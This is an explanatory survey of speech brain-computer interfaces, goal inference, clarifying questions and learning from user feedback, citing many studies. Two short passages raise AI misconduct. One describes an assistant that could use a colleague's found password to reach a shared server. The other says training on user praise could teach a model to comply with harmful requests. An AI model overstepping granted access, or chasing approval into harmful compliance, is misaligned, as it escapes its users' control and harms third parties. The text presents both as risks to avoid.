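The fullest record of someone relying on such a system comes from the man with ALS at UC Davis mentioned earlier. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used it for more than 3,800 hours, nearly all of them without researchers present once his care partners were allowed to set up the equipment. He kept a full-time job and wrote almost two million words at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about six a minute with a head-controlled mouse. In Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*, he said he uses the interface for about 70 hours a week.

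As he attempts to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is trying to make. A language model turns these estimates into words from a 125,000-word vocabulary, which appear on the screen as he goes. When he finishes, the system re-evaluates the whole sentence by searching for the most likely word sequences with a larger statistical model and rescoring them with a large language model. With the latest decoder, this re-evaluation took 1.2 seconds for a typical sentence of under 20 words and about five seconds for a longer one.

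The vocabulary is also a prior, because any word outside it has a probability of zero. In an earlier study of the same man, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the decoder got 99.6% of words right on the first day with a vocabulary of 50 words. On the second day, with more training data but a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got 90.2% right. Accuracy with the larger vocabulary later rose to 97.5%.

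In the home study, he could correct the text by gaze or with a cursor that he controlled through the implant. He then rated it and could have the computer read it aloud in a voice modelled on his own from before the disease, or type it into another program. Nothing had to leave the system until he had seen it. These were his ratings for 183,060 sentences:

| Rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
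| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by him | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

The study's headline figure of 92% combines the first three rows. "Mostly correct" meant at least about two thirds of the words were right. He rated strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, but the researchers couldn't check his ratings because only he knew what he had meant to say.

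The paper also reports a word accuracy of more than 99%, measured when he read sentences from a screen and tried to say them aloud, at about 31 words a minute. At home he came to prefer mouthing the words silently, which was faster and less tiring. In the reading test, silent speech gave 96.5% accuracy at about 50 words a minute. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors were independent, about 90% of them would be perfect at 99% word accuracy and 68% at 96.5%. The actual figure of 53% suggests that free conversation was harder to decode than prompted sentences, as Card and colleagues acknowledge.

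He corrected only about a quarter of the sentences that came out wrong, partly because the correction screen wasn't available for the first seven months. When he did correct a sentence, he changed between one and two words on average. He left many small errors alone, presumably because the listener would understand or because fixing them wasn't worth the interruption. But some errors are impossible for anyone else to notice because the sentence is still good English. For example, he rated "thank you and i will have this later" as having one wrong word.

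Some features of the interface let him control his tone as well as his words. He can switch a profanity filter on or off, and the researchers added sound effects at his request, such as a sad trombone. A filter he couldn't switch off would be another prior of zero, because it would rule out swear words even when he meant them. He is the system's only user so far, and someone with different electrodes or a different illness might have a very different experience.

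### Protecting an unusual sentence

A decoder can show several candidates and let the user choose. The goat sentence would then be available, because it would be second on the list even at w = 1. With a real vocabulary, though, the list may fill up with variations on the common sentence, such as "tell the guest I said hello". The decoder could avoid this by reserving one place for the best candidate at a low w. Choosing from a list is quick for the UC Davis participant, who selects a button by looking at it for a second or less, but slower with P300 selection. Either way, the user has to read and compare sentences, which may be hard for people whose condition affects language as well as movement.

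Marking uncertain words takes less effort from the user, but a decoder can easily mark the wrong ones. In the example, the combined score gives "guests" a probability of 98%, so a system that marks words below 80% would leave it unmarked. Marking words where the signal and the language model disagree would be better. It would catch "guests", because the signal alone favours "goat" 20 to 1. The listener could also then ask about the marked word.

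Spelling letter by letter lets the user write names and invented words that no list contains. ChatBCI-Assist always offers this option, and the UC Davis system has both an on-screen keyboard and a spelling mode in which the user attempts to say letters. Spelling is slow, so it suits one difficult word better than a whole conversation. The language model also must not correct the finished spelling, because it could change "goat" back into "guests".

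An adjustable w would let users give the language model less weight for a joke or a poem and more when they are tired and their signals are weak. The UC Davis participant can already adjust his cursor's speed and click sensitivity in a similar way. Adjusting w is simplest in a decoder that scores candidates with separate signal and language models. In Brain2Qwerty v2, the fine-tuned language model writes the sentence, so training fixes the balance between signal and language model, and the user has no obvious w to adjust. Such a system could at least show the encoder's raw characters under the finished sentence. A user who saw "cars ate nit alliwed" under a sentence about falling down the stairs would know at once to reject the sentence.

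## Inferring the goal behind a message, and when to ask

An assistant that receives every word correctly still has to work out what the writer wants. Much of the reasoning behind a helpful robot arm applies here too, because the goal is hidden, the assistant can assign probabilities to the possible goals, and acting on the wrong one has bad consequences.

Other parts don't carry over. A robot with a camera can list the possible goals, such as three cups on a table, but nobody can list in advance everything a person might mean by "make this essay better". People push a joystick to move the arm, and the push reveals their goal only as a side effect, whereas they choose their words to be understood. The assistant can also ask a question, which most of the robot systems described earlier could not do. And the user may not have decided what they want, in which case the assistant has no settled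 goal to infer.

### Treating the speaker as cooperative

In the earlier example, people who wanted tidier formatting and people who wanted old material deleted were equally likely to type "clean up this file", so the message did not change the assistant's belief about which they wanted. Real users who want code deleted are probably less likely to type it, because "delete the unused code" is clearer and takes hardly more effort. Suppose 50% of people who want formatting type "clean up this file", compared with 20% of people who want deletion. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the message raises the probability of formatting to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%, because a user who wanted deletion would more often have typed something else.

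An assistant can infer what a user wants from their choice of one wording over a clearer one. Researchers call this pragmatic inference. It assumes that the user knew about the clearer wording and could have chosen it. Someone who has never opened a file may not know that it contains unused code, so their vague message is weaker evidence of whether they want that code deleted.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that reasons in this way about words and actions together. In one test, a player crosses a grid to reach one of four gems, often behind locked doors. The assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors. The player takes some steps and then gives one instruction, such as asking for "the red key" when there are three.

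For each gem, CLIPS plans how the player and the assistant could reach it together. It uses the exponential behaviour model, so efficient plans are more probable. It then assumes that the player mentions only a few important steps of the plan, because long messages take effort. A language model estimates how likely the player's sentence is as a way of expressing those steps. In simplified form, the belief is:

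P(gem | actions, message) ∝ P(gem) × P(actions | plan for that gem) × P(message | plan for that gem)

A player who heads towards the yellow gem and asks for a red key probably wants the key that opens a door on that route. If the player asks for one red key but the route needs two, CLIPS fetches both. In a household version of the test, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that they need three of each.

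The table shows the average probability that each version gave to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

On the gem problems, 100 human judges averaged 0.67. A perfect score was impossible because some problems fitted several gems equally well. The results show that a message and a few actions together can identify a goal that neither would identify alone. But the researchers designed the 55 problems themselves, and a program played the person the assistant helped. CLIPS also has to consider every possible goal in turn, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge becomes impractical when there are many.

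CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. For example, if there are two red doors, it unlocks the one that leads to both likely gems. This is essentially hindsight optimisation again and has the same weakness of giving no value to learning the goal. CLIPS therefore never asks "Which red key?", and the researchers leave such questions to future work.

### Letting a language model propose the goals

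A system can have a language model propose likely goals, as CASPER did for the robot arm, instead of starting from a fixed list. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to do this using a user's history. A reader who highlights a technical term, for example, might want a definition, a comparison with related terms, or an explanation of where the idea came from.

IntPro either answers directly or first writes one or more candidate explanations. Each explanation describes what the reader did, what they may want, and the clue that supports this reading. It then searches that reader's past records for similar explanations. Records that match several candidates rank higher, and IntPro uses the best matches to choose the final intent.

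A search for the highlighted words alone would tend to find old passages on the same topic, whatever the reader wanted at the time. The researchers tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, asking it to infer why someone had written each post. The model was right 47% of the time without the person's history, 60% when it searched that history using the post itself, and 64% when it searched using a candidate explanation. On the reading task, accuracy under the same three conditions was only 36%, 37% and 38%.

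IntPro writes its explanations freely, but it must still choose its final answer from a list of 12 reading intents or 7 reasons for posting. It doesn't calculate a probability for each candidate, so it has no direct measure of its uncertainty. Its best version was right on 51% of the reading examples. An assistant that always acted on such guesses would be wrong about half the time, so it is important to know when to ask.

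### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "clean up this file." There is a 60% chance they want it reformatted, a 30% chance they want unused code deleted, and a 10% chance they want it rewritten. A wrong guess wastes ten minutes of the user's time, and answering a question takes one. If the assistant reformats the file without asking, it has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes. Asking takes one minute if the answer makes the goal clear.

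The assistant should therefore ask whenever:

(1 − probability of the leading goal) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of a question

With these numbers, the break-even probability is 0.9. If a wrong guess wasted only two minutes, it would be 0.5, and the assistant should reformat the file without asking.

This rule depends on accurate probabilities, as does a copilot's decision to override a veto. It also requires that the user can answer. If the user says "I don't know" and the assistant falls back on its best guess, the question has added a minute to the expected four minutes. In this example, asking is still worthwhile unless this happens more than three quarters of the time.

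Asking after 20 minutes of work wastes more time on average, because there is a 40% chance that the work was for the wrong goal. The expected time lost is then 1 + 0.4 × 20, or nine minutes. But an agent that asks before it has read the file may not know what to ask. It might learn only by reading the file that one section holds the sole copy of some settings. A sensible order is to read the file, ask, and then edit.

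### The most informative question is not always the best

A yes-or-no question can't always separate three goals. "Only reformat?" splits the probabilities into 0.6 and 0.4, so its answer gives 0.97 bits of information on average. "May I delete code?" splits them into 0.3 and 0.7 and gives 0.88 bits, assuming that only people who want deletion say yes. If the assistant can ask only one of these questions before acting, the better choice depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be.

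The table shows the total expected cost in minutes, including the question. Other wrong guesses still cost ten minutes.

| | A wrong deletion costs 10 minutes | A wrong deletion costs 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reformat without asking | 4 | 4 |
| Ask "Only reformat?" | 2 | 4 |
| Ask "May I delete code?" | 2 | 2 |

When all mistakes are equally bad, the two questions are equally useful, even though one gives more bits of information, because either one leaves a 10% chance of a wrong guess. When nobody can undo a deletion, "Only reformat?" becomes worthless. If the user says no, deletion is the most likely remaining goal at 75%, but it is too risky, so the assistant does better to rewrite the file, even though that is wrong 75% of the time. After "May I delete code?", the assistant deletes only if the user clearly says yes, and otherwise reformats.

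If the assistant may ask a second question when it needs one, starting with "Only reformat?" is again better, averaging 1.4 minutes compared with 1.7. A single question offering all three options is best, at one minute, if the user can read and answer it just as quickly.

### Training an assistant to ask

Language models often guess instead of asking, partly because of how developers train them. If the reward depends only on the next reply, a complete answer usually looks more helpful than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, addressed this by rewarding each reply for where it leads:

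value of a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

During training, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation from each possible reply. A second language model scores how engaging the conversation is. In one example, the user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also removes common words and converts everything to lower case, which the user did not want. The trained model first asks about such choices. The reply with the wrong assumptions scored higher when the reward measured immediate helpfulness, but the question scored much higher when the reward included two future turns.

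In simulated tests, the trained models did 18.5% better on average than the best alternative. This is a relative gain for a small model on hard tasks. On the coding problems, for example, the share of programs that passed rose from 11% to at most 14%.

Wu and colleagues also tested the assistant with 201 people who each wrote a document over at least eight turns. The assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. This is stronger evidence than the simulations, although the participants were paid to write on set topics and may have had less at stake than someone writing for themselves.

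On a separate set of questions about texts, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also failed to answer directly on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Suppose, as in the file example, that asking saves three minutes when a request is ambiguous and wastes one when it is clear. CollabLLM's behaviour would then be better than GPT-4o's only if more than about 17% of requests were ambiguous. The right amount of asking therefore depends on how often a user's requests are ambiguous.

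### How often agents ask

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know when to use a tool, answer directly or ask. Its benchmark, WildToolBench, has 1,024 tasks in 256 conversations. Language models drafted the conversations from patterns in real user logs, and people checked and labelled the correct response. During the test, models respond to these fixed conversations rather than to a simulated user.

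The models were poor at recognising when they needed more information, and often used a tool when they should have asked a question. GPT-5 responded correctly to 32% of the tasks that required a question, compared with 84% of those that needed no tool. Among the models in the main comparison, Gemini 2.0 Thinking did best on the tasks that required a question, with 52% correct.

The benchmark's best-known result is that none of the 57 models completed more than 15% of the conversations. This understates how well the models do on single tasks, because a conversation counts only if all four of its tasks are right. Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 61% of individual tasks right, and four independent tasks at that rate would all succeed about 14% of the time, close to its actual score. The leading models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest agents.

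*SWE-Clar* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For each of 100 sets of incomplete requirements, a model questions a client and then builds the software. The benchmark scores the questions separately from the finished program, so researchers can check whether better answers lead to better software. However, GPT-5.6 Luna both plays the client and judges the results. Yu and colleagues argue that language models are unrealistically flawless when they play users. The simulated client also always replies at once, which makes questions less of a burden than they would be for a real person in a meeting.

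Other benchmarks measure slightly different skills. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming problems ambiguous by leaving out information, removing constraints or using vaguer words. Its instructions tell the agent to ask if anything is unclear, so it tests how well an agent asks when prompted, not whether it would ask unprompted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes two benchmarks for long tasks, LHAW and HiL-Bench. On LHAW, models differed widely in when and how they asked. HiL-Bench penalises unnecessary questions as well as missed ones, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything.

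### When the user has not settled on a goal

All of this assumes the user has an answer to give. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the draft without knowing why, and requests "a unique tone". When the assistant asks which tone, the user can't say. They see one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant, and only then realise that they want something personal but restrained.

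To train an assistant for such cases, the researchers built a simulated user whose preferences form a tree. At first the user may know only that a poem should include an animal. The next level down is "a pet", followed by "a cat". The user can't mention a preference until the assistant has asked about it specifically or shown an example of it. Questions or examples that come close also help. The assistant earns one point for each preference it uncovers, minus a penalty of up to one point for long replies.

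Gemini 3 Flash simulated the user in the main tests. The scores are percentages of the preferences that at least one model, but not all, uncovered. All three assistants use the same small Llama model.

| | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Best DiscoverLLM version | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

CollabLLM did worse than the untrained model on all three tasks because it mostly asked questions that the simulated user could not answer. DiscoverLLM more often offered concrete options. But the simulator's rules largely determine this result, because they prevent users from answering open questions about a preference they haven't formed, which real people can sometimes do.

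The researchers therefore also ran a study with 75 people who each wrote a story, poem or essay. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for one instructed to help users discover what they wanted. If the groups were equal in size, DiscoverLLM's lead over the untrained model was one person (21 out of 25 compared with 20), so this measure provides almost no evidence of an improvement.

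The study better supports one of the simulator's assumptions, that people refine their preferences without reversing them. Only four of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal. But participants took about 15 minutes on average, and people may change their minds more often over a longer project.

The assistant also risks shaping the goal it is trying to infer. The simulated user has a hidden leaning towards a cat from the start, so the assistant can reveal this preference but not create it. A real user with no leaning might adopt whatever the assistant showed them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this would give the assistant more influence over what people come to want. Some participants found the options "a bit standardised", and a satisfied user may not have seen an option they would have liked more.

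An interface can leave more of this exploration to the user. *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) describes one where people can start a new branch from any message and see all the branches on a map. In a five-day study, 24 people used it for their own work. They mostly worked in the ordinary chat and used the map to revisit and compare alternatives. Some kept to their usual chat habits, and it was not always clear which earlier messages a branch included.

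### The burden of questions

A question takes time to read and answer, and it interrupts the user. The CollabLLM study also tested a model that was instructed to ask questions but not retrained. The study reported that people spent about 6% longer with this model than with the ordinary one. One participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". CollabLLM avoided much of this, but it too sometimes asked people to repeat information.

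Assistants can reduce the burden on users by asking related questions together. Suppose each interruption takes 40 seconds and each answer takes another 20. Three separate questions would take three minutes, but three on one form would take 100 seconds. This works only if no question depends on the answer to another; someone planning a trip, for example, can't sensibly choose activities before choosing a destination.

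*Prism* (Liao, Liao and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that groups independent questions in one table and holds back those that depend on earlier answers. The researchers trained it on simulated conversations and report that it cut task time by 34.8% and raised users' ratings of the interaction by 14.4%, compared with an older system that asks questions one after another. It still put questions in an illogical order in 11.5% of cases.

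Some questions aren't worth asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which tested software agents with a simulated user, distinguishes between whether the missing information would affect the result and whether the user could provide it. A customer can say what a program should do but may not know which internal function is at fault. Answers to poor questions can also make the agent's work worse by adding irrelevant material for it to process.

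The form of the question matters even more when the user writes by brain signal. At five words a minute, a ten-word answer takes two minutes, while choosing from a list may take a single selection. An open question that a fast typist could answer easily could be more trouble for this person than a wrong guess. The assistant should offer options, including "none of these", so that the user isn't limited to goals the model predicted.

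### When history becomes a habit

Using someone's history can help an assistant ask fewer questions, but it can also mislead the assistant. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of IntPro: one that never consulted the user's history, one that always did, and one that decided each time whether to consult it. The table shows how often each version was right.

| | Never | Always | Decides each time |
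|---|---|---|---|
| Reading highlights | 48.7% | 45.4% | 51.5% |
| Scripted dialogue | 67.3% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| Weibo posts | 75.5% | 77.2% | 79.6% |

On two of the three datasets, always consulting past records was worse than ignoring them. In one case, a reader highlighted "cyber kill chain" and wanted a definition, but a past record about nearly the same term led the model to infer that they wanted the term's history. The harm may depend on the model, since always consulting past records helped the larger Gemini model on all three datasets.

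To teach IntPro when to consult history, the researchers had it attempt each training example eight times. Training gave more reward to correct answers without history if most attempts succeeded, and to correct answers with history if most failed. The trained model consulted history for 12% of the reading examples and 45% of the Weibo posts.

These tests used fixed records labelled by people, so they could not show what happens when an assistant's own guesses become part of the history. Suppose a user has asked for a cleanup ten times and wanted reformatting in nine of them. The assistant's prior for reformatting is 90%, just high enough for it to stop asking. Over the next ten requests, the user again wants deletion once, but the assistant reformats every time and records each job as a success. The history now shows reformatting in 19 of 20 requests, so the prior rises to 95%, although the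 user's habits have not changed.

The assistant could avoid this by learning only from goals that the user stated or confirmed, and by giving old records less weight. It should also let the current message override the history. Suppose the user writes "clean up this file, it's full of things we no longer use", and this wording is 20 times as likely from someone who wants deletion as from someone who wants reformatting. The probability that the user wants reformatting then falls from 90% to 31%, and the assistant should ask. Users also need a way to see and correct what the system has concluded about them, especially if their work or health has changed.

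### Knowing the goal does not give permission

An assistant can infer a goal correctly and still lack permission to pursue it in the way it plans. Suppose a user wants a failing test to pass, and the assistant finds a colleague's password that would let it change a shared server. Knowing the user's goal does not entitle the assistant to use that password, and the user may have no right to allow it either. Conversely, an assistant may have access to a whole folder when the user wants changes to only one file.

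The act-or-ask calculation can't determine whether an assistant has permission to act. If a wrong deletion wastes 100 minutes and a question takes one, an assistant following the calculation would delete without asking once it is more than 99% sure that the user wants this. That may be acceptable for the user's own notes, but not for a file that belongs to someone else. Limits on what an assistant may touch therefore work better as fixed rules, like the reserved stop signal for a robot arm, than as another factor in the calculation. The assistant can act on a good guess within those limits, but it needs approval from someone entitled to give it before going beyond them, however sure it is of the goal.

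Approval covers only the action the agent asked about. If a user answers yes to "May I delete the unused code in this file?", the agent learns what they want and what it may do in that file. The answer does not give it permission to delete code from the next file, even if the user would probably want that too.

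## Learning from corrections and other sparse feedback

When an assistant misreads a goal, the user's reaction is new evidence about what they wanted. They may delete a word, repeat the request, click a thumbs-down or do nothing. A system that learns from these reactions can improve during ordinary use, without recalibration sessions or clarifying questions. But most reactions convey little information, and they depend on many things besides whether the user got what they wanted.

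### Brain responses to a machine's mistake

When someone sees a machine make a move they consider wrong, their EEG shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential, with peaks about 300 and 500 milliseconds after the move. The response takes no effort, so it could provide feedback even from someone who can't press a button.

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) used error potentials to teach a cursor on a row of nine squares, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm. Twelve able-bodied people first watched about 350 movements, some of them deliberately wrong, while the researchers trained a detector to recognise error potentials in their EEG, which took 25 minutes on average. Each device then started moving at random, and only the participant knew the target.

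After every movement, the detector judged whether the participant had seen a mistake. The device used this judgement as the reward in Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward + discount × best Q from the new position − old Q)

Q is again the value function. If moving left from the fourth square often produces an error potential, the value of that move falls and the device chooses it less often.

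The detector was right only about 73% of the time, but the devices reached between 12 and 13 targets on average in 100 movements, compared with about two when they moved at random. The robots also learned to reach targets that the researchers had not used to train the detector. The researchers could not identify the direction of movement from the same EEG features better than chance, so the detector probably did not rely on eye movements.

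A mediocre detector can be good enough for learning because its errors tend to average out. If it is right 75% of the time and classifies the same movement nine times, the majority result is right 95% of the time, assuming independent errors. A single classification is much less useful. If the device makes a mistake on 20% of its movements, only 43% of this detector's alarms will follow a real mistake.

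This is a problem for systems that correct each mistake immediately. In *Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017) used error potentials to control a Baxter robot as it chose between two objects. Their participants were untrained, unscreened members of the general population. If a robot switches objects after every alarm, its final choice is right as often as the detector is. A detector that is right 75% of the time would therefore help a robot that guesses at random but harm one that already chooses correctly 80% of the time, just as a noisy veto can harm a confident copilot.

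Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) noted in their review, *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, that fewer studies had tried to prevent future mistakes than to correct current ones. More recent work has applied the idea to harder tasks. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a seven-jointed arm learned to reach around obstacles faster with error potentials and a simple reward for success than with the reward alone. Its final success rate was sometimes higher too, depending on how much weight the researchers gave the EEG.

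*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier systems for reducing error potentials to a yes or no. A 55% probability of a mistake then has the same effect as a 95% probability. If the reward is instead 1 minus twice the probability of a mistake, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.9, so less certain detections have less influence.

Iturrate and colleagues' participants only had to watch, and the researchers asked them to limit blinks and eye movements to rest periods. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) point out that researchers know little about how well error potentials can be detected while people do something else. The user must also notice the mistake, so in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, Liu, Iwane and colleagues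 (2026) propose using EEG feedback to train people to notice subtle errors.

### Learning from backspaces

A deleted word is a much clearer sign of a mistake than an error potential. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, built a typing interface that learns from backspaces. If the user deletes a selection, the system gives it a reward of 0, and if the user keeps it, a reward of 1. A neural network learns to predict this reward from the user's input and the selection. The system then combines the prediction with the probabilities from the existing decoder:

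P(selection | input) ∝ P(user keeps it | input, selection) × existing decoder's probability

Suppose the existing decoder gives "tea" 60% and "coffee" 40%, but the user has usually deleted "tea" after similar inputs. If the network predicts that the user would keep "tea" 20% of the time and "coffee" 80% of the time, multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.12 for "tea" and 0.32 for "coffee". After normalization, the probability of "coffee" rises to 73%.

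Twelve people tested X2T by looking at one of eight words on a screen while a webcam recorded their eyes. The existing gaze decoder became less accurate during the session, possibly because head position and lighting changed. X2T stayed about as accurate as it was at the start, and it was more accurate than the existing decoder for 10 of the 12 participants. Participants gave reliable feedback, deleting mistakes and keeping correct words in 98.6% of cases.

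Gao and colleagues also replayed handwriting samples from 60 people and simulated the backspaces. One interface got 99.5% of characters right for the person it learned from, but at most 3.3% for three other people. Adapting this closely to one person is good for a personal device, but it means one user's corrections can be useless or harmful for another.

In a pilot study, one person used X2T with electrodes on the surface of the brain. X2T chose the right action 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the existing decoder on the same recordings. The existing decoder never chose the top button, while X2T recognised 70.2% of the attempts to select it. However, X2T had also learned from 2,913 newer examples, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from backspaces and how much from the newer data.

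A backspace provides less information about the intended word than keeping the word does. If eight words are equally likely, keeping the selected word identifies the right one, which provides 3 bits. Deleting it rules out only one of the eight, which provides 0.19 bits. X2T also requires a reliable way to delete, such as a button or a breath-controlled switch. If backspaces came from the same noisy decoder as the words, many correct words would get a reward of 0.

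### Learning without labels

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, tried to do without even a backspace. They assumed that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive, whatever they are trying to do. Their system scores an interface by the mutual information between the user's commands and the changes that follow:

score = H(command) − H(command | state before and after)

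H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The score is high when users give varied commands and each has a recognisable effect. The system starts with a random interface, lets the user try it for ten rounds, calculates the score, and uses the scores so far to choose the next interface.

Twelve people tested this with a mouse whose movements the software rotated by an unknown angle. In less than half an hour, the system found settings much better than random ones. However, it tended to settle on either no rotation or a 180-degree rotation, which sends the cursor the opposite way. A perfectly reversed mouse is as predictable as a normal one, so both get the same score. Similarly, a system can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites using behaviour alone.

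The formula also captures confusion less well than the researchers suggest. On a scrambled keyboard where each key always types the same wrong letter, anyone could work out the key from the letter, so the second term is zero however confused the typist is. In the mouse study, the score still tracked performance closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This may be because confused users sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where different pushes have the same effect, or because regular behaviour was easier for the network that estimated the score to learn.

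Reddy and colleagues found another problem when they applied the score to old recordings of Lunar Lander. An assistant that prevented crashes got low scores because it ignored many of the player's commands. But by keeping the spacecraft in the air, the assistant gave the player more influence over where the craft landed. When the researchers compared commands with the end of the round instead of the next moment, higher scores correlated with better performance. The designer therefore has to know how soon a command should take effect.

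### Reactions in conversation

People who use language models react in many ways, and most reactions have more than one plausible explanation.

| Reaction | It may mean | It could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thanks | The answer helped | The answer was flattering, or the user is polite |
| Thumbs-down | The answer failed | The answer was correct but unwelcome |
| Editing the answer | The changed words were wrong | The user is building on a good draft |
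| Rephrasing the request | The answer missed the goal | The user has thought of something new |
| Complaint | The answer has the stated fault | The user is mistaken |
| Silence | The answer was good enough | The user gave up |

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of all messages, users tried again and added feedback, such as a clarification. In another 4.8% they repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were attempts to improve an earlier answer. Many satisfied users have already left by then, so this doesn't mean that answers get worse as conversations go on.

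Estimates of how often users give feedback depend on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Software also identifies feedback unreliably. In the conversations they had labelled in full, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and about 39% of the messages it identified as feedback were not feedback.

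Even clear praise can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some users praised the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing, or to encourage it to go further. A system trained to earn more praise could therefore learn to comply with harmful requests.

### Who gives feedback

Ratings can also mislead because only a few people give them. Suppose 80% of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the system receives eight positive and ten negative ratings. About 56% of the ratings are then negative, even though 80% of users are satisfied.

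The other 982 users give no rating, and 792 of them are satisfied, so silence raises the probability that a user is satisfied only from 80% to 81%. If one user stayed silent after 17 answers of the same quality, the probability would rise only to about 89%, even if each decision to stay silent were independent.

Now suppose a friendlier tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to click thumbs-up but doesn't make anyone more satisfied. There are now 16 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, so the negative share falls from 56% to 38%. Someone comparing the two versions by their ratings would conclude that the new one is much better.

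More ratings reduce random error but don't remove the bias that arises when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. A developer who knew those rates could correct for them. For example, if 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users respond, eight positive ratings indicate 800 satisfied users and ten negative ratings indicate 200 dissatisfied users. To learn the rates, the developer has to ask some users who wouldn't normally respond. A survey of 400 randomly chosen users would estimate the satisfied share to within about four percentage points if they all answered.

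### Training on what users write

Liu and colleagues tested whether such feedback improves a model. One version learned only to favour answers that drew praise over those that drew complaints. Other versions learned to imitate new answers by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model that was sometimes given the user's complaint. The table shows scores after training on WildChat, where higher is better. MT-Bench has short, simple questions, while WildBench has longer and more detailed ones.

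| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Sign of the feedback only | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

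New answers written using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but did much worse on WildBench than new answers written without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's instructions are already clear, so a model that has learned to look for unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Most of the improvement in Mistral came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no feedback.

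Jin and colleagues had a small Llama model revise its answers in light of the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the revised answers, using a summary of that user's preferences. When another model compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones, the Llama model won 32.5% of the comparisons before this training and 52.0% after. A version trained on answers rewritten without the user's feedback won 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for less than a third of the gain. In a separate test, ten people preferred the version trained with feedback to the untrained model 72.6% of the time.

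The method also relied on a filter that removed low-quality examples, including revisions that scored lower than the original answer. Without the filter, the gain in the comparisons with ChatGPT fell from 23.4 percentage points to 2.5. Jin and colleagues had also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training data with ones by Llama, so the users' feedback was about answers that Llama had not written.

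In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that studies like these underestimate the value of feedback because the models that judge the answers often fail to detect the improvement. They asked two models to revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the user's problem from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

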